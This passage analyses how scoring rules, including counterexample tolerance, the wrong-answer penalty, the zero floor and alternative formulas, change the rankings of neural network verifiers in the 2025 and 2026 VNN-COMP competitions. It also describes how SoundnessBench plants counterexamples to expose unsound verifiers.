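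The inputs are a more likely cause. An attack often pushes input values to the edge of the permitted range, where a tiny rounding error can put them just outside it. The exact check would then reject the counterexample even if the network's output clearly violated the property.

### Why α,β-CROWN gained 33 points

α,β-CROWN had 1,493 proofs, 1,082 counterexamples and no wrong answers in both lists, but its total rose from 1566.9 to 1600.0. The gain came from two benchmarks on which a rival lost the lead.

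On cifar100, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of the 200 instances and earned 1,290 points in both lists. Under zero tolerance, NNV led the benchmark with 190 proofs and 1,900 points, so α,β-CROWN scored 1,290 / 1,900 = 67.9. Under the small tolerance, 19 of those proofs became wrong answers:

171 × 10 − 19 × 150 = −1,140 points

NNV's score fell from 100 to 0. α,β-CROWN now had the most points and scored 100, a gain of 32.1.

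The remaining 1.0 came from metaroom, where networks recognise objects in a room from slightly different camera positions. Under zero tolerance, PyRAT led with 1,000 points to α,β-CROWN's 990. Two refuted proofs reduced PyRAT's points to 680, which raised α,β-CROWN's score from 99.0 to 100.

The same effect partly offset other verifiers' losses. The changes below are calculated from the unrounded scores, so they can differ by 0.1 from what you get by subtracting the published totals.

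| Verifier | cifar100 | metaroom | safenlp | soundnessbench | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | +32.1 | +1.0 | 0 | 0 | +33.1 |
| NeuralSAT | +12.9 | +1.0 | 0 | −84.0 | −70.1 |
| PyRAT | +21.4 | −31.3 | 0 | 0 | −9.9 |
| CORA | +2.5 | +1.0 | 0 | −36.0 | −32.5 |
| NNV | −100.0 | +1.0 | 0 | 0 | −99.0 |
| nnenum | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 0 | −64.4 | 0 | −64.4 |

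PyRAT lost 31.3 points on metaroom but regained 21.4 on cifar100, where its own answers had not changed. nnenum, which took fifth place from NNV, gained only half a point.

A tolerance has no such effect if no verifier finds a counterexample. None did on yolo, an object-detection benchmark in the extended track. NNV had 71 proofs there and α,β-CROWN had 61, so α,β-CROWN scored 85.9 in both lists.

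### Were the refuted proofs false?

Under the small tolerance, 433 more answers counted as wrong, and most of them probably were. The clearest cases are the 30 on soundnessbench. The α,β-CROWN team designed this benchmark and planted a counterexample in each of its 50 instances, so none of the properties hold. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for every instance, while NeuralSAT claimed to prove 12 of the properties and CORA 18.

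All 30 false proofs earned points under zero tolerance. They accounted for CORA's entire score of 36.0 on the benchmark and for 24.0 of NeuralSAT's 84.0. Judging this benchmark by its known answers would have lowered NeuralSAT's official total to 1346.2 and CORA's to 951.2, but neither tool's rank would have changed.

SobolBox's 382 refuted proofs on safenlp come from a sampling method that the tool's author calls unsound. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 safenlp instances and found that the property holds in only 433, but under zero tolerance SobolBox received credit for 795 proofs.

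NNV's 19 refuted proofs matter most for the ranking. NNV's team writes that the tool uses both exact methods and conformal prediction, a statistical technique that can handle larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The running times suggest that NNV used conformal prediction on cifar100. Its proofs there took about 75 to 80 seconds, while α,β-CROWN needed about 10 seconds for some of the same properties and 58 for another.

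NNV reported a proof on every cifar100 instance except ten, all of which had counterexamples. Of its 190 proofs, α,β-CROWN confirmed 100, found counterexamples to 19 and could not settle the other 71. The benchmark's designers had kept some instances with known adversarial examples, around 18% of the total, to expose unsound verifiers. It is therefore much more likely that the 19 properties are violated than that rounding errors created all the counterexamples.

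NNV's fifth place depends on the cifar100 benchmark. If NNV had skipped it, its total under zero tolerance would have been 696.4, below nnenum's 740.3. With the small tolerance, nine of the 19 refutations would have been enough to put NNV behind nnenum, but eight would not.

PyRAT's two refuted proofs on metaroom are harder to judge. PyRAT's team says that its calculations account for rounding errors. Some camera movements in this benchmark are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, so the permitted changes to some pixels may be small enough for even a tolerance of 0.000001 to matter. The two properties could hold exactly and fail only when the tolerance is applied, in which case PyRAT was penalised for correct proofs.

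The small-tolerance ranking probably shows more accurately which verifiers made mistakes, even though zero tolerance is easier to defend as a rule. A verifier that proves the stated property should not lose points because a slightly different property is false. In 2026 the organisers adopted a different rule that still gave near misses full points but did not let them refute a proof.

### Both lists under other rules

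Removing the penalty or the zero floor does not change any place in the zero-tolerance list:

| Verifier | Published, zero tolerance | No penalty | No zero floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 (1) | 1566.9 (1) | 1566.9 (1) |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 (2) | 1470.3 (2) | 1430.2 (2) |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 (3) | 1228.4 (3) | 1228.4 (3) |
| CORA | 987.2 (4) | 1080.2 (4) | 953.8 (4) |
| NNV | 796.4 (5) | 796.4 (5) | 796.4 (5) |
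| nnenum | 740.3 (6) | 740.3 (6) | 740.3 (6) |
| SobolBox | 593.3 (7) | 640.5 (7) | 108.3 (7) |

CORA gains 93.1 points without the penalty, nearly all on cersyve, a benchmark of 12 instances about safe control. CORA solved 11 of them and got one wrong, which with the penalty left it with −40 points and a score of 0. SobolBox loses 485 points without the floor because it gave 33 wrong answers on sat_relu, the benchmark of translated logic formulas.

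With the small tolerance, both changes affect the order:

| Verifier | Published, small tolerance | No penalty | No zero floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1600.0 (1) | 1575.4 (1) | 1600.0 (1) |
| NeuralSAT | 1360.1 (2) | 1453.9 (2) | 1060.1 (3) |
| PyRAT | 1218.5 (3) | 1232.5 (3) | 1218.5 (2) |
| CORA | 954.6 (4) | 1045.8 (4) | 381.3 (6) |
| nnenum | 740.8 (5) | 740.8 (6) | 740.8 (4) |
| NNV | 697.3 (6) | 797.3 (5) | 608.9 (5) |
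| SobolBox | 529.0 (7) | 605.2 (7) | −457.6 (7) |

Without the penalty, NNV's remaining 171 proofs are enough to win cifar100 again. It regains fifth place, and α,β-CROWN loses 24.6 points.

Without the floor, PyRAT overtakes NeuralSAT for second place and CORA drops from fourth to sixth. Both changes come from soundnessbench, where NeuralSAT and CORA produced proofs known to be false. The best verifier there had only 500 points, so each 150-point penalty lowers a benchmark score by 30. NeuralSAT ends at −300 on this benchmark and CORA at −540.

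The choice of tolerance affected the rankings more than the increase in the penalty from 100 to 150. Switching the tolerance swaps NNV and nnenum, while returning the penalty to 100 would not change any place in either list. But the tolerance affects the order only because wrong answers carry a substantial penalty. With no penalty, both lists have the same order, and with the small tolerance NNV would have kept fifth place at any penalty up to 60 points.

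## 2026: exact checking, and a third place decided by the penalty

In 2026 the organisers went back to a single ranking and checked counterexamples more strictly. Eleven teams entered 13 verifiers. PyRAT gave no wrong answers and came third, 88.1 points ahead of NeuralSAT, which gave 94 wrong answers. NeuralSAT would have been third if wrong answers had carried no penalty.

### The new check

Ladner and colleagues describe a two-step check. The organisers first check the submitted input against the property's input condition, and it fails if it lies outside the permitted range by any amount. They then run the network on that input, always with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 under Python 3.12 on a CPU.

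If the resulting output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample earns 10 points, and every rival that reported a proof loses 150. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns 10 points but does not count against rivals that reported a proof.

Suppose verifier A reports that a digit-reading network always recognises a certain 7, and verifier B submits a picture that the network supposedly reads as a 1. The points depend on the picture and on how far the 1 is ahead of the 7 in the organisers' run:

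| B's picture | Score of the 1 minus score of the 7 | Points for B | Points for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the permitted range | 0.00002 | 10 | −150 |
| Within the permitted range | −0.00004 | 10 | 10 |
| Within the permitted range | −0.0003 | −150 | 10 |
| One pixel too bright by 0.0000001 | 0.5 | −150 | 10 |

If the 1 trails by 0.00004, A and B contradict each other and both earn full points.

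The organisers defend the new rule as a compromise between the small tolerance of 2025, which could make a correct proof count as wrong, and no tolerance, under which a verifier could lose 150 points over a rounding difference.

The organisers also admit that their own run has finite precision, while many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, so a counterexample very close to the boundary can still end up in the wrong class. Keeping the software fixed makes the verdict repeatable, but the verdict still depends on that software. The hardware also varied slightly, because the organisers ran each check on the type of machine that the verifier's team had chosen. Ten verifiers used one type, and nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple used another.

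At least one pair of contradictory answers scored in 2026. The extended track had a new 50-instance benchmark on adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN had 34 accepted proofs there, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each had 17 accepted counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance had both. Unless the scoring contains an error, the counterexample must have been a near miss.

How that near miss was treated may have decided who won the extended track. α,β-CROWN finished with 600.0 points and Vibecheck with 574.0. If one near miss had refuted one of α,β-CROWN's proofs, α,β-CROWN would have scored 69.4 on the benchmark instead of 100, and Vibecheck would have won the track by 576.0 to 569.4.

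### The ranking

The organisers presented these results for the regular track in Lisbon on 24 July:

| Place | Verifier | Total | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
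| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Vibecheck is a newcomer from Stony Brook University, which also produced nnenum. Its team had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write it over two months. Vibecheck finished 65.4 points behind first place, and the organisers found no wrong answers among its 3,108.

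Agate accounts for 955 of the 1,135 wrong answers. The bug that spoiled its counterexamples cannot explain all of these errors. On nn4sys, for example, Agate reported a violation although α,β-CROWN had proved all 194 properties. Based on the totals for nn4sys, cgan2026 and ml4acopf_2024, at least 14 of its wrong answers were on properties that α,β-CROWN had proved.

The organisers recorded no wrong answers in the extended track, so no change to the penalty or the zero floor affects its ranking.

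### Two benchmarks with known answers

For two of the 24 regular benchmarks, the designers knew at least some of the answers in advance. The organisers did not use these answers for scoring, but both benchmarks made it more likely that a rival would refute a false proof.

In SAT ReLU, each network encodes a logic formula. A very small one might be "A or B, but not both". Each input represents one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One half of the network calculates whether the formula is true, and the other half detects inputs strictly between 0 and 1, which are neither true nor false. In a counterexample, the first half's output must be at least 1 and the second half's at most 0. For the small formula, A = 1 and B = 0 is a counterexample. A counterexample therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution, as 50 of the 100 formulas do. The formulas have up to 100 variables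 and up to five times as many conditions.

Eight verifiers found counterexamples for all 50 formulas with a solution, so a false proof on any of these would probably have been caught. The other 50 formulas have no valid counterexample, so a false report of a violation should fail the check. CORA proved all 50 formulas without a solution, so its one wrong answer, which lowered its score by 15 points, must have been on a formula with one. SuperSimple had 65 correct answers and 14 wrong ones, and its score on the benchmark fell from 65 to 0.

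The α,β-CROWN team's benchmark, soundnessbench_2026, uses networks with planted counterexamples. *SoundnessBench* describes how to make one:

1. The designers generate 20 random inputs for each network. For ten of them they also pick a random point near the limit of the permitted change, at 98% or more of the maximum in every coordinate, and assign it a wrong label.
2. They train the network towards two conflicting goals. It should give the wrong label at the ten planted points, and it should resist attacks everywhere else.
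3. They attack the finished network much harder, with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps from each, and discard every planted point whose instance this breaks.

The second step is the difficult one. Ordinary training would push the wrong label's score at the planted point ever higher, and attacks would then find the point easily. The designers instead use the loss

max(0, score of correct label − score of wrong label + 0.01),

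which is zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01, so the training stops pushing there. They also found that resisting a new attack often made the network vulnerable to an older one, so they trained it on the attacks of the last 300 rounds together. For two of the networks, they measured how far a planted point was from the nearest input with the correct label. The average distances were only 0.00026 and 0.00073, although the permitted changes were 0.5 and 0.2.

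The other ten inputs have no planted counterexample. They keep developers from assuming that every property is violated and switching off proofs for the whole benchmark. The competition's 2025 version lacked this protection, and Kaulen and colleagues mention in their description that all its instances were violated. The 2026 version probably has it, since five verifiers each had exactly 14 accepted proofs on its 60 instances, and α,β-CROWN also had 45 counterexamples.

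In the original experiments, planted counterexamples exposed an error that comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have revealed. Both verifiers reported false proofs on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image with their averages, because they relied on the same library, auto_LiRPA. The library treated neighbouring patches as if they never overlapped and gave no warning when they did. Its developers fixed the error after they received the test cases.

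But a well-hidden counterexample is also hard for rivals to find, so they may not refute a false proof. In the original experiments, the verifiers found few of the planted counterexamples, and none in several types of network. The penalty could work on soundnessbench_2026 because α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39. With weaker entrants, false proofs on the same instances might have raised a verifier's total. Scoring against the known answers would remove this dependence on rivals.

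Each error also lowers the score more on these small benchmarks. A 150-point penalty equals 28.3 points of the benchmark score on soundnessbench_2026 and 15.0 on SAT ReLU, but only 1.4 on safenlp_2024, which has 1,080 instances.

No such safeguard exists on vit_2023, the transformer benchmark where ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances and nobody found a counterexample. Marabou had also reported a proof for every instance of this benchmark in 2023, and its results turned out to be unsound. *SoundnessBench* tested that version of Marabou on two transformers with ten planted counterexamples each, and Marabou reported false proofs for nine of the ten on one and all ten on the other.

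ACT's proofs may still be correct. Its team says the program compares sampled runs of the network with its calculated bounds to detect errors of this kind. However, ACT did not enter soundnessbench_2026, and the competition's version of that benchmark contains no transformers. If ACT scored 0 on vit_2023, its total would fall to 550.3 and the totals of five other verifiers would rise, but the ranking would not change.

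### How the penalty decided third place

All of NeuralSAT's wrong answers were on safenlp_2024 and soundnessbench_2026:

safenlp_2024: 963 × 10 − 86 × 150 = −3,270 points

soundnessbench_2026: 27 × 10 − 8 × 150 = −930 points

Both benchmarks counted as 0 for NeuralSAT. Without the penalty, it would have scored 89.2 and 45.8 on them, for a total of 1860.4. PyRAT would have lost 4.0 points, because α,β-CROWN would then have led soundnessbench_2026 with 590 points, ahead of Vibecheck, which won with 530.

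The next table varies the penalty and keeps the zero floor:

| Penalty | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1860.4 | 1809.5 | NeuralSAT |
| 10 | 1839.4 | 1810.1 | NeuralSAT |
| 23 | 1811.5 | 1811.0 | NeuralSAT |
| 24 | 1809.3 | 1811.0 | PyRAT |
| 50 | 1774.8 | 1812.8 | PyRAT |
| 100 | 1735.0 | 1813.6 | PyRAT |
| 150 | 1725.5 | 1813.6 | PyRAT |

PyRAT is third with any penalty of 24 points or more, so the increase from 100 to 150 made no difference. A 24-point penalty would be very mild for programs that are supposed to prove their answers, because a verifier would still benefit from guessing when it was only 71% sure. In these results, PyRAT therefore takes third place under any penalty strict enough to discourage guessing.

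It is less clear what NeuralSAT did wrong, because Ladner and colleagues count false proofs together with missing or invalid counterexamples. On safenlp_2024, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 418 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. NeuralSAT had 390 accepted proofs, so at most 28 of its 86 wrong answers were on properties that hold. At least 58, and probably all 86, were on violated properties, where NeuralSAT either reported a false proof or submitted a counterexample that failed the check.

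Failed counterexamples seem more likely. NeuralSAT's 573 accepted counterexamples and 86 wrong answers add up to 659, close to the full 662. In 2025, under the more lenient check, it earned points for 645 counterexamples on safenlp. nnenum shows the same pattern, with 636 counterexamples in 2025, then 579 accepted counterexamples and 54 wrong answers in 2026.

As in 2025, rounding at the edge of the permitted range could explain such failures. For example, the 32-bit format that many programs use stores 0.1 as roughly 0.1000000015, so an input set to an upper limit of 0.1 slightly exceeds it.

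If the organisers had counted the 86 answers on safenlp_2024 as no answer and kept every other penalty, NeuralSAT would have had 1814.6 points to PyRAT's 1813.6. Solving one more instance on soundnessbench_2026 would then have put PyRAT back ahead of NeuralSAT. Removing only the penalties for NeuralSAT's eight errors on soundnessbench_2026 would have raised its score to 1776.4 and left it in fourth place.

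The penalty was fair even if rounding caused the errors. A verifier can check that a counterexample is within the permitted range before submitting it, and eight other verifiers had between 639 and 662 counterexamples accepted on safenlp_2024. But if rounding was the cause, NeuralSAT lost third place by mishandling the edge of the permitted range, and the ranking is weak evidence of whether it or PyRAT is better at proving properties. NeuralSAT had 53 more proofs than PyRAT and 95 fewer accepted counterexamples.

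PyRAT has a stronger claim to third place if the extended track also counts. It scored 478.0 there, and NeuralSAT did not take part. Across both tracks, PyRAT would be more than 400 points ahead of NeuralSAT even without a penalty.

### 2026 under other rules

The recalculated totals for all 13 verifiers are below, with places in brackets.

| Verifier | Published | No penalty | Penalty of 100 | No zero floor |
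|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 (1) | 2360.9 (1) | 2353.4 (1) | 2344.0 (1) |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 (2) | 2268.5 (2) | 2278.6 (2) | 2278.6 (2) |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 (3) | 1809.5 (4) | 1813.6 (3) | 1813.6 (3) |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 (4) | 1860.4 (3) | 1735.0 (4) | 1519.7 (4) |
| NNV | 1149.5 (5) | 1149.5 (5) | 1149.5 (5) | 1149.5 (5) |
| CORA | 1055.5 (6) | 1067.8 (6) | 1060.5 (6) | 1055.5 (6) |
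| Bright | 1000.5 (7) | 1000.5 (7) | 1000.5 (7) | 1000.5 (7) |
| n2v | 984.5 (8) | 981.9 (8) | 984.5 (8) | 984.5 (8) |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 (9) | 728.2 (10) | 665.3 (9) | 520.3 (10) |
| ACT | 650.3 (10) | 764.8 (9) | 658.3 (10) | 594.7 (9) |
| nnenum | 489.3 (11) | 617.3 (11) | 523.6 (11) | 389.3 (12) |
| SobolBox | 450.8 (12) | 545.8 (12) | 450.8 (12) | 395.8 (11) |
| Agate | 0 (13) | 80.4 (13) | 0 (13) | −6935.0 (13) |

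A penalty of 100 gives the same order as the published ranking. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on the benchmark its own team had designed. That lowered its score on the benchmark from 100 to 83.0 and put Vibecheck ahead there, but α,β-CROWN still ranks first overall under all of these rules.

ACT passes SuperSimple if either the penalty or the zero floor is removed. It also stays ahead with any penalty up to 87 points. Seven of ACT's ten wrong answers were on dist_shift_2023, where it also solved 65 of the 72 instances. Without the penalty, its score on that benchmark rises from 0 to 90.3. The other three wrong answers were on ACAS Xu, where ACT reported violations of properties that several rivals had proved.

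Without the floor, SuperSimple loses 145.0 points on SAT ReLU, while ACT loses only 55.6 on dist_shift_2023. Without the 100 points from vit_2023, where it has 200 unchecked proofs, ACT would rank behind SuperSimple with or without the floor.

SobolBox passes nnenum by 6.5 points if negative scores count in full. nnenum loses 100 points for one wrong answer on the tiny cersyve benchmark, while SobolBox loses 55 for two wrong answers on cgan2026. nnenum's 54 wrong answers on safenlp_2024 had already lowered its score there from 77.9 to 2.9, but it would have finished eleventh even without the penalty.

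The floor also limited NeuralSAT's losses. Of its 94 wrong answers, 27 came after its points on the benchmark had fallen below zero. Counting them in full would have lowered its score by another 205.8 points, but it would still have finished fourth because NNV was far behind.

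## The results under formulas VNN-COMP has not used

The recalculations for each edition kept the core of VNN-COMP's formula, in which every benchmark is worth up to 100 points and a proof earns as much as a counterexample. Other competitions score differently. Applying five other formulas to the organisers' published tables leaves most of the leading places unchanged. But two of the five, which penalise a single error severely, would have put Vibecheck first in 2026 instead of α,β-CROWN. The 2025 figures below use the official zero-tolerance results unless stated otherwise.

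### Counting solved instances

A plain count of correct answers gives every instance the same weight. It is easy to explain, and no verifier's result depends on how well a rival did. ACT's 200 unchecked proofs on vit_2023, for example, would no longer lower anyone else's score. Ladner and colleagues publish such counts but do not rank by them. In 2026 the first four places would stay the same, and these would change:

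| Verifier | Published total | Solved instances |
|---|---|---|
| NNV | 1149.5 (5) | 1,991 (6) |
| CORA | 1055.5 (6) | 1,776 (7) |
| Bright | 1000.5 (7) | 2,048 (5) |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 (9) | 1,551 (10) |
| ACT | 650.3 (10) | 1,558 (9) |

Bright, from the University of Kent, entered 11 benchmarks, while NNV has results on those 11 and eight more. NNV solved only 197 instances on the extra eight, but they earned it 338.9 points, nearly a third of its total. The extra benchmarks therefore help NNV under equal weighting but make almost no difference under a plain count of solved instances.

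The main objection to a plain count is that the number of instances in a benchmark mostly reflects the time limit per instance. A benchmark may normally take up to six hours. safenlp_2024 fills that time with 1,080 instances of 20 seconds each, and vggnet16_2022 with 18 instances that average 20 minutes. A plain count would make the first benchmark worth 60 times as much as the second. safenlp supplied 32% of all regular-track instances in 2026 and 40% in 2025.

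If the 2025 ranking had counted solved instances, safenlp alone would have moved NNV from fifth place to seventh. NNV solved 1,101 instances, fewer than nnenum (1,596) and SobolBox (1,439). Without safenlp, NNV would have been ahead of both, with 753 instances to nnenum's 620 and SobolBox's 429. SobolBox's total also includes the 382 safenlp proofs that rivals' counterexamples refuted under the small tolerance. With the small tolerance, the count gives the same order as the published scores.

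Earlier editions show similar shifts. In 2024 nnenum would have taken third place from Marabou, 1,398 instances to 1,394, and NNV would have dropped from fifth to seventh. In 2022 CGDTest would have dropped from fifth to seventh, and FastBATLLNN from ninth to last.

A count of correct answers also ignores wrong ones. If each correct answer earned 10 points and each wrong one lost 150, with no weighting of benchmarks and no floor at zero, NeuralSAT would have finished tenth in 2026 instead of fourth. Its correct answers would have earned 26,370 points, and its 94 wrong answers would have deducted 14,100.

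### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

Participants propose most of the benchmarks and vote on which ones count towards the main ranking, so a ranking position that depends on a single benchmark is weak evidence of a verifier's general ability. Leaving problems out has a partial precedent in SMT-COMP, which removes problems that every solver solved in under a second in earlier years (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*).

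α,β-CROWN would have come first in 2026 no matter which single benchmark was removed. It led Vibecheck by 65.3 points, and the largest part of that lead, 38.9 points, came from traffic_signs_recognition_2023, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. At least four benchmarks would have to be removed for Vibecheck to come first: traffic_signs_recognition_2023, challenging_certified_training_2026, vggnet16_2022 and vit_2023.

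Third place is less secure. Without safenlp_2024, NeuralSAT would have finished ahead of PyRAT, with 1725.5 points to 1716.6. NeuralSAT scored 0 on that benchmark, so only PyRAT would have lost points. But leaving out safenlp_2024 would also hide nearly all of NeuralSAT's errors, which is a good reason not to read too much into such removals.

| Benchmark left out in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| safenlp_2024 | NeuralSAT passes PyRAT for third |
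| cersyve, collins_rul_cnn_2022 or dist_shift_2023 | Bright passes CORA for sixth |
| acasxu_2023, cifar100_2024, malbeware, relusplitter_2026, sat_relu, tinyimagenet_2024 or tllverifybench_2023 | n2v passes Bright for seventh |
| challenging_certified_training_2026, cora_2024, dist_shift_2023, linearizenn_2024, ml4acopf_2024, soundnessbench_2026 or tinyimagenet_2024 | ACT passes SuperSimple for ninth |
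| collins_rul_cnn_2022 or metaroom_2023 | SobolBox passes nnenum for eleventh |

Of the 24 possible removals, 17 change the ranking, but only one affects the top five. The order of CORA, Bright and n2v means little, because it depends on which moderately difficult benchmarks happened to be in the track.

For other editions, the published totals are enough to settle many cases, because leaving out one benchmark cannot reverse a lead of more than 100 points. In 2025 every lead was larger than that except NNV's 56.1 points over nnenum, which would have been reversed if either cifar100 or dist_shift had been left out. With the small tolerance, nnenum led NNV by 43.5 points and would have lost fifth place if either malbeware or safenlp had been left out. Leaving out any one benchmark would not have changed the top three in 2024 or the top four in 2022.

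In 2021 α,β-CROWN led VeriNet by only 74.7 points, but here too, removing any one benchmark would have left it in first place. VeriNet scored 95.0 points below the maximum of 800, and it lost 27.9 of those points on ACAS Xu, verivital and mnistfc. It therefore cannot have trailed α,β-CROWN by more than 67.1 points on any other benchmark, and it trailed by far less on those three. Third place did depend on one benchmark, because oval would have passed ERAN without cifar10_resnet.

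### Double weight for proofs

Proofs are usually harder to find than counterexamples. In 2026, for example, SuperSimple had 85% as many accepted counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. SV-COMP, a yearly competition between programs that check software for errors, awards two points for a correct proof and one for a correctly reported violation.

The recalculation gives 20 points for a proof and 10 for a counterexample, and keeps the 150-point penalty and the zero floor:

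| Verifier | 2026 published | 2026, proofs doubled | 2025 published | 2025, proofs doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 (1) | 2347.8 (1) | 1566.9 (1) | 1550.8 (1) |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 (2) | 2276.7 (2) | – | – |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 (3) | 1797.3 (3) | 1228.4 (3) | 1188.3 (3) |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 (4) | 1720.2 (4) | 1430.2 (2) | 1450.4 (2) |
| NNV | 1149.5 (5) | 1086.2 (5) | 796.4 (5) | 765.3 (5) |
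| CORA | 1055.5 (6) | 1075.2 (6) | 987.2 (4) | 1021.1 (4) |
| Bright | 1000.5 (7) | 985.0 (7) | – | – |
| n2v | 984.5 (8) | 873.5 (8) | – | – |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 (9) | 607.3 (10) | – | – |
| ACT | 650.3 (10) | 645.9 (9) | – | – |
| nnenum | 489.3 (11) | 511.9 (11) | 740.3 (6) | 722.6 (6) |
| SobolBox | 450.8 (12) | 391.3 (12) | 593.3 (7) | 614.0 (7) |
| Agate | 0 (13) | 0 (13) | – | – |

The only change is that ACT and SuperSimple would swap ninth and tenth place in 2026, because SuperSimple relied mostly on counterexamples. ACT would be ninth only because of the unchecked proofs on vit_2023, and without them it would have had 545.9 points. The order of the 2025 small-tolerance ranking would also stay the same.

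Doubling the weight of proofs has a more serious drawback, which does not show in the totals. VNN-COMP checks counterexamples but not proofs, so the formula gives more points for the less reliable answer. On the 2025 soundnessbench, NeuralSAT's 12 false proofs would have lifted it to 540 points, ahead of α,β-CROWN, which had 500 points for finding every counterexample. SobolBox's score on safenlp would have risen from 64.4 to 98.5, mostly because of proofs based on sampling.

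The higher reward also encourages guessing. With 20 points for a proof instead of 10, a doubtful proof would raise a verifier's expected score if its chance of acceptance exceeded 88.2%, down from 93.75%. Doubling the weight of proofs would therefore make more sense once verifiers have to submit proofs that others can check.

### Forfeiting a benchmark after one wrong answer

Under forfeiture, one wrong answer reduces a verifier's score on the whole benchmark to 0. Someone who needs a guarantee may not care whether a verifier made one mistake or ten on the kind of network they use, because a single false proof casts doubt on the rest. The 2011 ASP Competition, a contest between solvers for answer set programming (a language for stating problems as logical rules), used this rule. Like VNN-COMP, it gave up to 100 points per problem and added them up. A solver that gave one incorrect answer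 on a search or optimisation problem got no points for that problem.

In 2026 this rule would have changed the winner. α,β-CROWN would have lost its 83.0 points on soundnessbench_2026 for one wrong answer among 60. Vibecheck, with no wrong answers, would have won by 2278.6 points to 2260.9. CORA would have lost 84.0 points for its one wrong answer on sat_relu and dropped from sixth to eighth, behind Bright and n2v. nnenum would have lost 131.2 points, and SobolBox would have taken eleventh place from it.

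NeuralSAT would have kept the same total, because its 94 wrong answers were on two benchmarks where it already scored 0. Forfeiture therefore has the same weakness as the zero floor, in that a verifier loses no more points for wrong answers after its first on a benchmark.

A larger penalty would have had the same effect on first place. α,β-CROWN's 59 correct answers on soundnessbench_2026 earned 590 points, and the leader there had 530. To stay ahead of Vibecheck overall, α,β-CROWN needed a benchmark score of at least 17.7:

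(590 − penalty) / 530 × 100 ≥ 17.7

It would have won with a penalty of 496 points but lost with 497, more than three times the actual penalty, so first place was fairly secure against changes to the penalty alone.

α,β-CROWN's first place was much less secure against a second mistake. One more wrong answer on cersyve, cgan2026 or vggnet16_2022, which have only 12, 21 and 18 instances, would have made Vibecheck the winner under the official rules. On cersyve, for example, 11 correct answers and one wrong one would have given α,β-CROWN −40 points and a score of 0, reducing its total to 2244.0. One more wrong answer on any other benchmark would have left it in first place.

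The best objection to forfeiture in VNN-COMP is that it would treat one failure among 1,080 answers the same as one among ten, though the first is much weaker evidence against a verifier. The ASP Competition had only ten instances per problem in its main comparison of solvers, while a VNN-COMP benchmark can have over a thousand.

In 2025 forfeiture would not have changed any tool's place under either tolerance. In 2024 nnenum would have lost at least the 73.3 points it scored on linearizenn, and NNV would have taken fourth place from it. In 2022 CGDTest would have lost fifth place to PeregriNN. In 2021 the top five would have stayed the same, because Marabou already scored 0 on the only benchmark where it gave wrong answers. Debona would have lost 56.0 points for two wrong answers on the eran benchmark and dropped out of sixth place.

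### Fewest errors first

The strictest of the five formulas, which Winterer and colleagues define for SMT-COMP, ranks solvers by fewest errors, then by most correct answers, then by shortest running time. SMT-COMP applies this order only within a division, a group of related problems. The closest equivalent in VNN-COMP would be to rank verifiers separately on each benchmark. That would not have changed the winner of any regular-track benchmark in 2025 or 2026, because no winner had given a wrong answer on the benchmark it won.

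Applying the same order to a whole track changes the ranking drastically. With the published total breaking ties in the number of errors, Vibecheck would have won in 2026. α,β-CROWN would have dropped to sixth because of one error, and NeuralSAT would have dropped from fourth to twelfth.

The rankings for earlier years would have been even stranger. In 2022, α,β-CROWN would have finished eighth because it failed to save one correct counterexample. FastBATLLNN and AveriNN, which each entered only one benchmark, would have ranked above it. In 2021, Marabou would have dropped from fifth to last, while RPM would have risen from eleventh to sixth and DNNF from twelfth to seventh. In 2026, a program that never gave an answer would have ranked just ahead of α,β-CROWN because it would have made no errors.

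The formula also depends on the organisers being able to find the errors. SMT-COMP can check many answers against a known status, whereas VNN-COMP relies mainly on rivals' counterexamples. In 2024 NeVer2 had no recorded errors and would have risen to fourth place, even though at least eight of its accepted proofs contradicted accepted counterexamples. In 2025 NNV would have risen to third under zero tolerance but placed fifth under the small tolerance, which counted 19 of its proofs as wrong.

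For its overall ranking, SMT-COMP uses a milder formula. If a solver answers n of a division's N problems correctly and makes no errors, it earns

(n / N)² × log₁₀ N.

If a solver makes any error in a division, it gets −2 × log₁₀ N for that division instead. The square rewards solvers that come close to solving every instance. The logarithm gives larger divisions more weight, but not in proportion to their size. A benchmark with 1,080 instances would count 2.8 times as much as one with 12.

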